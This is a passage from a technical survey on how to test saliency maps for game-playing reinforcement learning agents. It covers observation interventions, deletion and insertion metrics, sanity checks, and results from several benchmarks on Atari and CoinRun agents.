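$$2\left[1 + \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right] R_{\max}\, D,$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward in absolute value. $D$ is the largest change in the agent's action probabilities, measured by total variation distance, which ranges from 0 to 1. If no alteration ever changes the action probabilities, the return can't fall.

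With rewards between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the limit is 19,802 × $D$, but the best and worst possible returns differ by only 200. The limit is therefore uninformative once $D$ exceeds about 0.01. A big change in the network's output might greatly reduce the agent's return or leave it unchanged.

### Experiments that measure the return

Zhang and colleagues tested agents on pictures with faint noise that an attacker calculated to change the agent's choice of action. The noise changed each pixel by at most 1/255 of the brightness range and did not affect the game itself. The table compares ordinary DQN agents with ones the team trained to keep the same top-ranked action under such noise.

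| Game | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent, with noise | Resistant agent | Resistant agent, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21.0 | −21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| Freeway | 34.0 | 0.0 | 33.9 | 23.7 |
| Bank Heist | 1,308.4 | 56.4 | 1,245.2 | 1,006.0 |

The ordinary Pong agent went from winning every point to losing every point. Only the picture changed, so the whole loss came from what the agent saw. But the noise covered the entire frame and the attacker chose it to do damage, so the experiment doesn't show which objects the agent relies on. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) uses the same model and defines the optimal adversary as the one that minimizes the expected return. Measuring an object's effect requires a specific alteration, such as erasing that object, rather than the most harmful one.

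The invisible Pong opponent that Delfosse and colleagues used is such an alteration. It reduced some agents to random play, but the researchers also trained agents that never received the opponent's position. These agents averaged 17.5 points in normal Pong, about as many as the others, and could also play against the invisible opponent. They won by hitting steep shots that the opponent had trouble reaching. An agent can therefore play Pong well without seeing the opponent, so the size of the effect that an object has through being seen depends on the agent as well as the game.

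The result for the ordinary agents is harder to interpret. Normal Pong always shows an opponent during a rally, so the empty left side of the court was unfamiliar to them, and some of their loss may come from this rather than from the missing information. Another test could keep two paddles and a ball in the picture by drawing the opponent's paddle at a height taken from another moment, while the real opponent played on as usual.

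Researchers had suspected that Pong agents watch the opponent. In *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021), agents learned a much better policy against an opponent that always followed the ball than against one that moved at random while the ball was travelling away from it. The paper suggests that the agents used the opponent's paddle as an additional clue to the ball's position. This is plausible, but a more predictable opponent may also be easier to beat, and comparing training results can't separate the two explanations.

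The CoinRun experiment by Hilton and colleagues is probably the closest to the constructed example. The trained agent rarely failed because of visible buzzsaws, but it failed about a third of levels when the buzzsaws were invisible. Removing them from the game should instead make it fail slightly less often, since they could no longer cause any failures, unless the agent also depends on buzzsaws in some other way.

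Other experiments change the game instead of the picture. Blüml and colleagues, for example, used Seaquest without enemies and Freeway with stationary cars. They measured performance relative to random play by subtracting the score that a random agent gets in the same version of the game. This subtraction doesn't reliably remove the effect that the change has on the score through the rules.

In the constructed example, an agent that jumps or walks at random with equal probability averages −5.5 with the enemy and −0.5 without it. The agent that jumps only when it sees an enemy beats random play by 4.5 points in the normal game and by 0.5 points without the enemy. Blüml and colleagues' formula would give an 89% drop in performance, although this agent plays perfectly in both versions and scores higher in the second. The drop occurs because random play is closer to perfect play in the easier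 game. The raw scores also fell sharply in some of their tests, such as Pong with a lazy opponent, so those results don't depend on the correction for random play.

### How long the change lasts

An agent often has several chances to react to an object. Suppose our agent first sees the enemy from three steps away and can jump over it from three, two or one steps away. Normally it jumps at once. If the experimenter hides the enemy for only the first one or two decisions, the agent walks on until it sees the enemy and then jumps, so the return is still −1. Hiding the enemy for all three decisions makes the agent walk into it, and the return falls to −10.

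The agent's sight of the enemy is redundant over time, much as an object's copies in stacked frames can be redundant. A standard identity in reinforcement learning describes the relation between short and long interventions. Let $\delta(s)$ be the change in expected return if the experimenter alters the observation for one decision in state $s$ and the agent then plays normally:

$$\delta(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid \nu(s))\, q^\pi(s,a) - v^\pi(s)$$

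If the experimenter alters the observation at every decision instead, the total change in return from the starting state $s_0$ is

$$\tilde V(s_0) - v^\pi(s_0) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\, \delta(s_t)\right],$$

where the average is over the states $s_t$ that the agent visits while the alteration lasts. Without discounting, the three decisions in the example contribute 0, 0 and −9.

In recordings of normal play, the agent always jumps from three steps away. Hiding the enemy in each recorded frame and averaging the results would therefore show no effect. Failing to see the enemy harms the agent when it is one step away, but it walks that close only if it has already failed to see the enemy twice. The local and global measures of Beechey and colleagues can differ for the same reason.

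A brief alteration can also have lasting consequences. If walking into the hidden enemy knocked the agent into a pit it had never visited in training, it might not know how to get out and might keep losing points after the enemy became visible again. Zhang and colleagues mention an earlier attack that altered only some of the observations and lured the agent to a state the attacker had chosen. Their own theory assumes that the alteration follows the same rule throughout the game, so an experimenter who hides an object briefly has to measure or calculate the effect separately.

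With stacked frames, "hiding the enemy once" can mean two things. In Blüml and colleagues' setup, the agent chooses an action every fourth game frame. If the experimenter erases the enemy from one frame as that frame enters the stack of four, the altered frame stays in the agent's input for four decisions, or about a quarter of a second of play, while the other three frames may still show the enemy. If the experimenter erases the enemy from all four frames for a single decision, the agent sees no enemy for that decision but sees it in all four frames again at the next. These interventions could easily have different effects on the return.

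### An experiment that fills all four cells

To fill all four cells for a trained agent, an experimenter has to control the game and the picture separately. CoinRun's buzzsaws would be a good choice because they don't move or affect other objects. Hilton and colleagues already have results for visible and invisible buzzsaws. The remaining tests need levels without buzzsaws and levels where the game draws buzzsaws that can't hurt the agent.

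Pong is less suitable because nobody returns the ball once the opponent is removed from the game, and a phantom opponent needs a source for its movements. The experimenter could replay the paddle's movements from an earlier game, but they would soon stop matching the ball. HackAtari, from Delfosse and colleagues, can change the colour of any pixel as well as the gameplay, so the experimenter could use it to hide objects in the picture or remove them from the game. To create a phantom, the experimenter would also have to draw the object onto each frame before the agent receives it.

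The experimenter should save the game shortly before the object starts to matter, then play all four versions from that point to the end. This avoids the extra assumptions that Pearl needs to estimate natural effects in medicine, where researchers can rarely test the same patient both with and without treatment.

Many Atari tests include random events. In Blüml and colleagues' setup, for example, the emulator repeats the previous action instead of the agent's choice a quarter of the time. Using the same random numbers in all four versions and averaging over many starting points both reduce the noise in the comparison. The experimenter should also run the test separately with the object hidden for one decision, for about a second, and for the rest of the game.

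Besides painting over empty patches as a control, the experimenter should run all four versions with an agent that ignores the picture. This checks that the experimenter has separated the picture from the game. The agent's return may change when the object is removed from the game, but it should stay the same when only the picture changes.

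## What a correct per-pixel claim must state, and how existing methods score

A coloured pixel in a saliency map stands for the claim that changing that pixel would have some effect. Researchers often publish maps without describing the experiment that would test this claim, so no result can show that those maps are wrong.

The claim "the agent looks at the ball" does not specify what result would refute it. If someone erases the ball and the agent makes the same move, a defender can reply that the agent looked at the ball but would have moved that way anyway, or that it remembered the ball from earlier frames. If only the value estimate changes, people can disagree about whether that counts as looking. The template that Atrey and colleagues recommend solves this problem for claims about what an agent has learned and how it behaves, but claims about pixels need their own conditions.

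### Turning a colour into a testable statement

| What the claim must state | What "the agent looks at the ball" leaves open | A version that can be false |
|---|---|---|
| The quantity affected | Logits, chosen move, value estimate or return | The probability of the move ranked highest in the original frame |
| The intervention and the replacement | Erasing, blurring or moving the ball, and for how long | Paint the ball in the background colour for one decision |
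| Whether the pixel changes alone or with others | One pixel, the ball in one frame, or the ball in the whole stack | All the ball's pixels, in all four stacked frames |
| The size and sign of the effect | Any change, in either direction | A fall of at least 0.2 on average |
| The frames and trained networks covered | One frame or all play, this agent or every agent | Frames from this agent's own games in which the ball is approaching its paddle |

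The full claim is: "In frames from this agent's own games where the ball is approaching its paddle, painting the ball the background colour in all four stacked frames for one decision lowers the probability of the top-ranked move by at least 0.2 on average." If the average fall is 0.05, the claim is false. Even if the claim is true, it covers only this one trained network, and the tests with a lazy Pong opponent showed how much agents can differ.

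The same conditions apply to vaguer claims. Atrey and colleagues found a paper claiming that an agent in a racing game recognised the time of day from the background colour and was preparing for a new race. A testable version would specify which action becomes more likely, and by how much, when someone changes the background of a daytime frame to the evening colour.

A claim about a single pixel has the same form, for example that replacing the pixel at row 40, column 52 of the newest frame with values from other frames lowers the probability of the top-ranked move by 0.03 ± 0.01 on average. A map of 84 by 84 pixels contains 7,056 such claims, so it needs a key that converts colours into numbers. Rescaling often destroys this information. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, for example, takes absolute values and normalises the maps before comparing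 several methods, which removes the sign and size of each effect. If every map is rescaled so that its brightest pixel equals 1, a frame in which nothing matters can look the same as one in which the ball decides the move.

### Two kinds of error

A saliency map can mark a pixel that has no effect or fail to mark one that has an effect. Changing almost any pixel changes a neural network's output slightly, so "no effect" has to mean an effect smaller than a stated tolerance.

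The first error makes people think that the agent uses something it ignores. The second hides a dependence, possibly a shortcut such as watching the opponent's paddle. Counting how many pixels a map gets right conceals both errors, because most pixels don't matter. Suppose 100 of the 7,056 positions matter, and a map marks 100 positions but gets only 60 of them right. It wrongly marks 40 positions and misses 40 others, yet it is correct for 98.9% of the frame. A map that marks nothing would be correct for 98.6%. Two error rates are more useful: 40% of the marked positions have no effect, and the map misses 40% of the positions that do.

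Whether a dark pixel is an error also depends on how the experimenter changes the pixels. If a map leaves the ball dark, erasing one of its four stacked copies may confirm the map, while erasing all four refutes it.

### Ways of scoring a map

Most scoring rules use only a map's ranking of the pixels. Rank correlation compares this ranking with the ranking by measured effect. It is 1 if the two are identical and −1 if they are reversed. Top-pixel overlap counts how many of the brightest pixels are also among those with the largest effects.

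Deletion and insertion curves don't require a separate measurement of every pixel. For a deletion curve, the experimenter removes pixels starting with the brightest in the saliency map, and the output should fall quickly. Poolpol and colleagues ran this kind of test on breast scans. For an insertion curve, the experimenter hides the whole frame and uncovers the brightest pixels first, so the output should rise quickly. The area under the curve summarizes the result as a single number.

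These rules can give different results. In a hypothetical example, a network gives its chosen move a probability of 0.80, and the effect of removing any of the six patches together is the sum of their separate effects.

| Patch | Fall in probability when removed | Rank in map A | Rank in map B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | 0.40 | 1 | 3 |
| Agent's paddle | 0.20 | 2 | 2 |
| Opponent's paddle | 0.10 | 3 | 1 |
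| Score | 0.02 | 6 | 4 |
| Wall | 0.01 | 5 | 5 |
| Empty court | 0 | 4 | 6 |

Both maps have a rank correlation of 0.77 with the measured effects and put the right three patches at the top. But map A misorders only patches that have little effect, while map B ranks the opponent's paddle above the ball, even though the ball has four times the effect. The deletion curve distinguishes the two maps, since the probability averages 0.16 over the six steps with map A and 0.25 with map B, and lower is better.

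None of these rules checks the size of the effects a map predicts. A map that gives the ball 1.0 and the paddle 0.99 gets the same score as one that gives them 1.0 and 0.5. Ranking by absolute values also ignores the sign. Testing both means comparing each predicted effect with the measured one, as the agreement condition of Madsen and colleagues requires.

Deletion and insertion also test growing groups of pixels rather than single pixels. If a network outputs the maximum of two inputs, uncovering either one restores the full output, but deleting either one changes nothing. If it outputs the minimum, deleting either one removes the output, but uncovering only one restores nothing. Insertion therefore favours maps that highlight enough pixels to produce the output, and deletion favours maps that highlight pixels the output requires. In both tests, most steps use partly hidden frames that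 the network was never trained on.

### When the map and the test use the same change

An occlusion map scores each patch by how far the output falls when the patch is painted black. If a deletion test also paints patches black, its first step repeats the measurement that ranked the top patch first, so no other map can produce a larger fall at that step. A map based on blur may therefore score worse on this test even if it measures the effect of blurring perfectly.

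If the claim is that these pixels matter when they turn black, the occlusion map should score highest because it is the ground truth for that claim. But a high score doesn't show that it is better at finding what matters to the agent under other changes.

Huber and colleagues used insertion instead of deletion in their benchmark because they thought deletion was too similar to the way perturbation methods make their maps. Insertion hides everything except the inserted pixels, whereas a single-patch test leaves the rest of the frame visible. But the hidden pixels still need replacement values, and their results show that the choice of values can determine which map scores best.

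### The 2022 benchmark on Atari agents

Huber, Limmer and André published the final version of their benchmark in 2022 and described it as the first computational comparison of how faithful different saliency maps are to game-playing agents. They trained one DQN agent on each of four games. The agents played Breakout and Space Invaders very well but Ms. Pac-Man and Frostbite badly. The researchers then tested five saliency methods on 1,000 frames from each game.

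Four of these methods were occlusion, the blur method of Greydanus and colleagues, SARFA and RISE. The fifth, LIME, divides the frame into regions of similar pixels, hides many combinations of regions, and fits a linear model that predicts the network's output from which regions are visible. The linear model's coefficients are the saliency scores. Huber and colleagues used LIME with three different algorithms for drawing the regions, so it accounts for three of the seven entries.

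They tried 4,918 combinations of settings, such as patch sizes and colours, and chose ones that did well on the insertion test and took no more than about three seconds per map. This gave every method a reasonable chance, but it also means the final scores show how well each method can do on this test after tuning, and are not an independent check of the tuned maps.

### Sanity checks with random weights

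A sanity check tests whether a map depends on what the network has learned. Huber and colleagues first randomised the output layer, as described earlier, then randomised the preceding layers as well, one at a time, drawing new maps after each step. They compared each new map with the original by rank correlation, local pattern similarity and edge similarity. Pairs of random maps averaged less than 0.04 on all three measures, so a high value indicates that two maps are alike.

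Most maps changed considerably. The exceptions were the blur maps, which sum over all the actions, and LIME's maps, where only the edges stayed similar. Huber and colleagues attribute LIME's result to its regions, whose borders depend on the frame and don't change with the weights.

A map can fail this check and still show the quantity it measures correctly. Suppose a network's hidden layers respond only to the ball. With almost any output weights, learned or random, changing the ball will change the logits and changing anything else will not. A correct map of the total change in the logits will then be bright over the ball both before and after randomising the output layer. The blur method's result is therefore a reason to doubt that the quantity it measures explains how the agent chooses between actions, but it doesn't show that the method measures that quantity wrongly.

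Passing the check proves even less. A program that used the weights to generate a meaningless pattern would pass, because the pattern would change whenever the weights did. Huber and colleagues accept this limit and use the checks only to identify methods that don't work at all.

### State value against choice of action

For the insertion test, Huber and colleagues hid the whole frame and uncovered 84 pixels at a time, about 1.2% of the frame. They measured the action value, which reflects the agent's estimate of the state, and the advantage, which reflects its choice of action. They divided the action value by its value on the original frame, and estimated the advantage as the action value minus the average over all actions.

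The table shows the average scores for hiding pixels by painting them black. Higher is better, and the LIME column gives the best score among LIME's three versions in each row.

| Game and quantity | Occlusion | Blur | SARFA | RISE | Best LIME | Random map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man, state value | 3.08 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 1.01 | 2.83 | 0.53 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, action choice | 1.23 | 0.15 | 1.70 | 0.21 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
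| Breakout, state value | 3.16 | 3.04 | 1.97 | 3.39 | 7.48 | 2.13 |
| Breakout, action choice | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.07 |
| Frostbite, state value | 5.65 | 0.58 | 1.53 | 2.40 | 5.12 | 0.51 |
| Frostbite, action choice | 0.59 | 0.20 | 1.22 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Space Invaders, state value | 1.01 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 1.11 | 0.56 |
| Space Invaders, action choice | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.13 |

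SARFA's rank depends almost entirely on whether the quantity is the state value or the choice of action. For the state value, it ranks sixth or last of the seven entries in every game, and in Breakout it does worse than a random map. For the choice of action, it ranks first in three games and second in Breakout. This makes sense because SARFA's formula ignores changes that affect all actions equally.

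For the state-value scores, Huber and colleagues divided the network's output by its output on the original frame, so every curve ends at 1. The size of the scores suggests that the horizontal axis runs from 0 to 1. If it does, a map that restored the original output at once and kept it there would score about 1, and Occlusion's 5.65 in Frostbite would mean that the network's value estimate for the partly hidden frames averaged more than five times its estimate for the original ones.

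The sign of the scores may explain part of this. An occlusion map keeps the sign, so it ranks an enemy last if hiding the enemy raises the estimated value. The insertion test then uncovers everything else first, and the network receives a frame without enemies. The blur method squares the changes it measures, so a threatening ghost and a useful pellet both get positive scores. Its low test scores may be partly due to the missing sign rather than a failure to find the pixels that matter.

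### The same maps with a different replacement

Huber and colleagues repeated the insertion test with random noise instead of black paint, and made occlusion maps with grey patches. The table gives the state-value scores in two of the games.

| How the researchers made the map | Ms. Pac-Man, black test | Ms. Pac-Man, noise test | Frostbite, black test | Frostbite, noise test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
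| Black patches | 3.08 | 0.54 | 5.65 | 0.56 |
| Grey patches | 0.32 | 2.98 | 0.50 | 3.54 |
| Random map | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.88 |

Occlusion maps made with black patches score highest on the black test, and those made with grey patches score highest on the noise test, probably because the noise averages to medium grey. When the patch colour and the test don't match, the maps score below random ones. Someone who ran only one of these tests could conclude that one version of occlusion is excellent and the other worthless.

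Blur doesn't avoid the problem, although it was meant to depend less on a choice of colour. In Ms. Pac-Man, with black in the map, SARFA scored 1.70 for the choice of action when the test also used black and −0.74 when the test used noise. With blur in the map, it scored 0.23 on the black test and 1.12 on the noise test.

Huber and colleagues conclude that none of the methods identifies the most relevant region in general, and that each measures something narrower. Painting over objects in Ms. Pac-Man with black erases them because the background is black. SARFA with black paint therefore shows which objects' presence affects the choice of action, and occlusion shows which affect the value estimate.

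### Deleting pixels during play

In the master's thesis *Evaluating Saliency Map Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, Helmboldt (2022) scored maps by the points an agent earned. At every step of Breakout, Helmboldt made a map, deleted the map's brightest pixels from the frame and let the agent act on the damaged frame. The test recorded how many pixels had to be deleted before the agent's score fell to 5% of normal.

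Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) did best of the eight entries for an agent that averaged 380 points. LRP passes the network's output backwards through the layers, dividing it among each neuron's inputs while keeping the total constant. It required deleting 0.5% of the pixels, compared with 1.4% for RISE and 1.5% for plain gradients.

Deleting the pixels LRP marked removed the ball and parts of the paddle. Deleting the pixels RISE marked removed a patch of bricks on the right but kept the ball and paddle visible. Both deletions ruined the agent's play to the same degree. Painting over random patches of the same size would show how much of the damage came from the picture being unfamiliar to the agent.

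SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients over noisy copies of the frame, never reached the threshold, even at the largest deletion tested, about 10%. It mostly marked empty court, which was already black, so painting those pixels black changed nothing. Marking them is an error if the claim is about the effect of painting pixels black, but the test doesn't measure whether an object appearing there would affect the agent.

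The thesis is weak evidence for an exact ranking of the methods, because the agent played one episode for each method and deletion level, and some scores varied greatly from one level to the next.

### VisionMask

Zuo, Khan and colleagues, in *Why the Agent Made that Decision*, presented at the IJCAI conference in 2025, trained a separate network to make the maps. Their method, VisionMask, produces one mask $m_a$ for every action $a$, with values between 0 and 1, and uses it to mix the frame $s$ with a background picture $r$:

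$$s_a = m_a \odot s + (1 - m_a) \odot r$$

The symbol ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. Training leaves the agent unchanged and rewards masks that make the agent choose $a$ when it sees $s_a$. It also rewards masks that leave the agent without a preference when it sees only the unmarked part of the frame, and penalises masks that cover too much.

A VisionMask map has a fairly clear meaning: if you keep the marked pixels and replace the rest with background, the agent will make the same move. This claim is about the marked pixels as a group, so you can't infer from it what would happen if any one of them changed.

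Zuo and colleagues compared VisionMask with five other methods in six environments, including Super Mario Bros, three Atari games and a driving simulator. They measured how often the masked frame led to the same action, and they also measured insertion and deletion. One of the five other methods, Explainer, also learns its masks. The table gives percentages for two of the environments.

| Method | Mario: same action | Mario: insertion (higher is better) | Mario: deletion (lower is better) | Ms. Pac-Man: same action | Ms. Pac-Man: insertion | Ms. Pac-Man: deletion |
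|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 78.7 | 30.2 | 27.0 | 84.5 | 37.7 | 32.7 |
| RISE | 80.5 | 38.0 | 18.9 | 92.6 | 45.7 | 26.2 |
| Blur | 16.9 | 20.2 | 56.4 | 46.1 | 14.2 | 39.1 |
| SARFA | 16.9 | 21.4 | 55.6 | 42.4 | 15.6 | 18.8 |
| Explainer | 92.2 | 49.0 | 23.6 | 97.6 | 59.2 | 19.6 |
| VisionMask | 95.9 | 67.6 | 20.4 | 98.7 | 62.8 | 17.0 |

The same-action test favours VisionMask because it uses the formula VisionMask was trained with, whereas the blur and SARFA maps were not designed as masks. The test also doesn't penalise maps that mark too much. A completely bright map would score 100% because it leaves the frame unchanged. RISE benefits from this, since its maps for Ms. Pac-Man preserve the action 92.6% of the time even though they are almost uniform, with a sparseness of 0.59 out of 100.

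Insertion and deletion are better evidence. VisionMask came first on both in every environment, except on deletion in Super Mario Bros. Some margins were tiny, such as 25.8 against 25.6 for insertion in the driving simulator. SARFA's rank again depended heavily on the test. In Ms. Pac-Man, it came second of six on deletion and fifth on insertion.

The replacement also affected VisionMask's scores. When Zuo and colleagues trained it for Super Mario Bros with black instead of the background, its insertion score worsened from 67.5 to 51.7, while its deletion score improved from 20.4 to 16.8.

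VisionMask makes masks even for actions the agent rejects, so it may also learn to produce masked frames that trigger the intended action without finding what triggered that action in the original frame. Removing a marked object from the original frame is a more direct test. Zuo and colleagues give three examples. In one, Mario stops moving left and jumps right once a piranha plant is removed. These examples support the maps, but the researchers selected them as illustrations.

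They also showed maps to 63 people, and over 89% found them helpful for understanding the agent's decisions. People can find an inaccurate map helpful, so this result doesn't measure correctness.

### Attention trajectories

*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (November 2025) tests predictions about whole objects and does not rank saliency methods. The researchers add up the saliency of all the pixels in an object, average the total over 50 frames, and compare the averages between agents and over training. They mainly use LRP.

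In Breakout, the bricks received about 60% of the saliency in agents trained with DQN and a related algorithm, QR-DQN. In agents trained with A2C and PPO, they received about 20%. The researchers then changed the bricks' colour and measured the relative change in score,

$$\Delta r = \frac{r_{\text{altered}} - r_{\text{normal}}}{r_{\text{normal}}}$$

For the DQN and QR-DQN agents, this approached −1, an almost complete failure. For A2C and PPO it stayed near 0, which agrees with Blüml and colleagues' result for a PPO agent tested with red bricks. Changing a similar number of pixels in the score display and the wall above had no measurable effect on any agent, so the failures weren't a response to just any colour change.

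Differences between algorithms could have other causes, but a further experiment makes the link between saliency on the bricks and harm from the new colour more convincing. DQN agents learn from a store of past experience. With a small store, their saliency on the bricks was only about 25%, and the new colour harmed them less. The effect was weaker for QR-DQN.

In a repeat of the main Breakout analysis, plain gradients, SmoothGrad and blur all found the strong preference for bricks in DQN and QR-DQN. But SmoothGrad also gave the bricks more weight than the other methods did in the PPO and A2C agents, even though the bricks' new colour didn't harm those agents. That may be an error of the first kind, though the agents could be using the bricks in a way that doesn't depend on their colour.

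A second experiment used a version of Pong with an extra ball that earned no reward. The agents' maps were partly bright over this ball, and in controlled trials the agents sometimes went for it. When hitting the extra ball did earn a reward, it became brighter in the maps than the other ball, and the agents preferred it. This links saliency to behaviour, but the experiment didn't change individual pixels.

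These experiments support comparisons such as "DQN depends more on the bricks than PPO does", but they don't establish which bricks matter in a given frame. They also don't establish whether the saliency concerns the choice of action or the value estimate, because the researchers used a hidden layer that feeds both outputs in A2C and PPO.

The researchers also give a weaker argument for choosing LRP. In the modified Pong games, LRP put more of its saliency on objects than the other three methods, which put over 60% on the background. Maps that concentrate on objects are easier to interpret, but if a network responds to the background, a correct map has to show it.

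### Human gaze and chess experts

Other researchers have checked saliency maps against human gaze or judgement. Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), who introduced the differentiable console in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, report that Nikulin and colleagues (2019) built saliency into an Atari agent and validated it against human eye-tracking. Maier and colleagues object that gaze is a behavioural substitute for the machine's own computation. To evaluate SARFA, Puri and colleagues compared the pieces its maps highlighted in a set of chess puzzles with the pieces experts considered important. According to Huber and colleagues, this measures whether the maps match human reasoning, not whether they are faithful to the agent's.

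A saliency map can disagree with people because it is wrong about the network or because the network uses different information than people do. A person playing Pong would probably watch the ball. If an agent follows only the opponent's paddle, a correct map would be dark over the ball and would match human gaze poorly, while a map that highlighted every moving object would score better. Chess annotations have the same weakness, since experts mark the pieces that explain why a move is good, and a program may have found that move by other means.

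Gaze has its own problems, because people notice things at the edge of their vision and may look at the empty spot where a ball is about to arrive.

Human data can still answer other questions. *Attention Trajectories* cites Guo and colleagues (2021), who found that the saliency maps of PPO agents grew more similar to human gaze during training, and that this accompanied better play. If the maps are accurate, this is an interesting fact about how agents learn. Expert annotations can show whether a map highlights pieces that a chess player would recognise as relevant, which matters if the aim is to teach people.

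A mismatch can also suggest an experiment. If human players watch the ball but the saliency map is dark there, researchers can test whether moving only the ball changes the agent's action.
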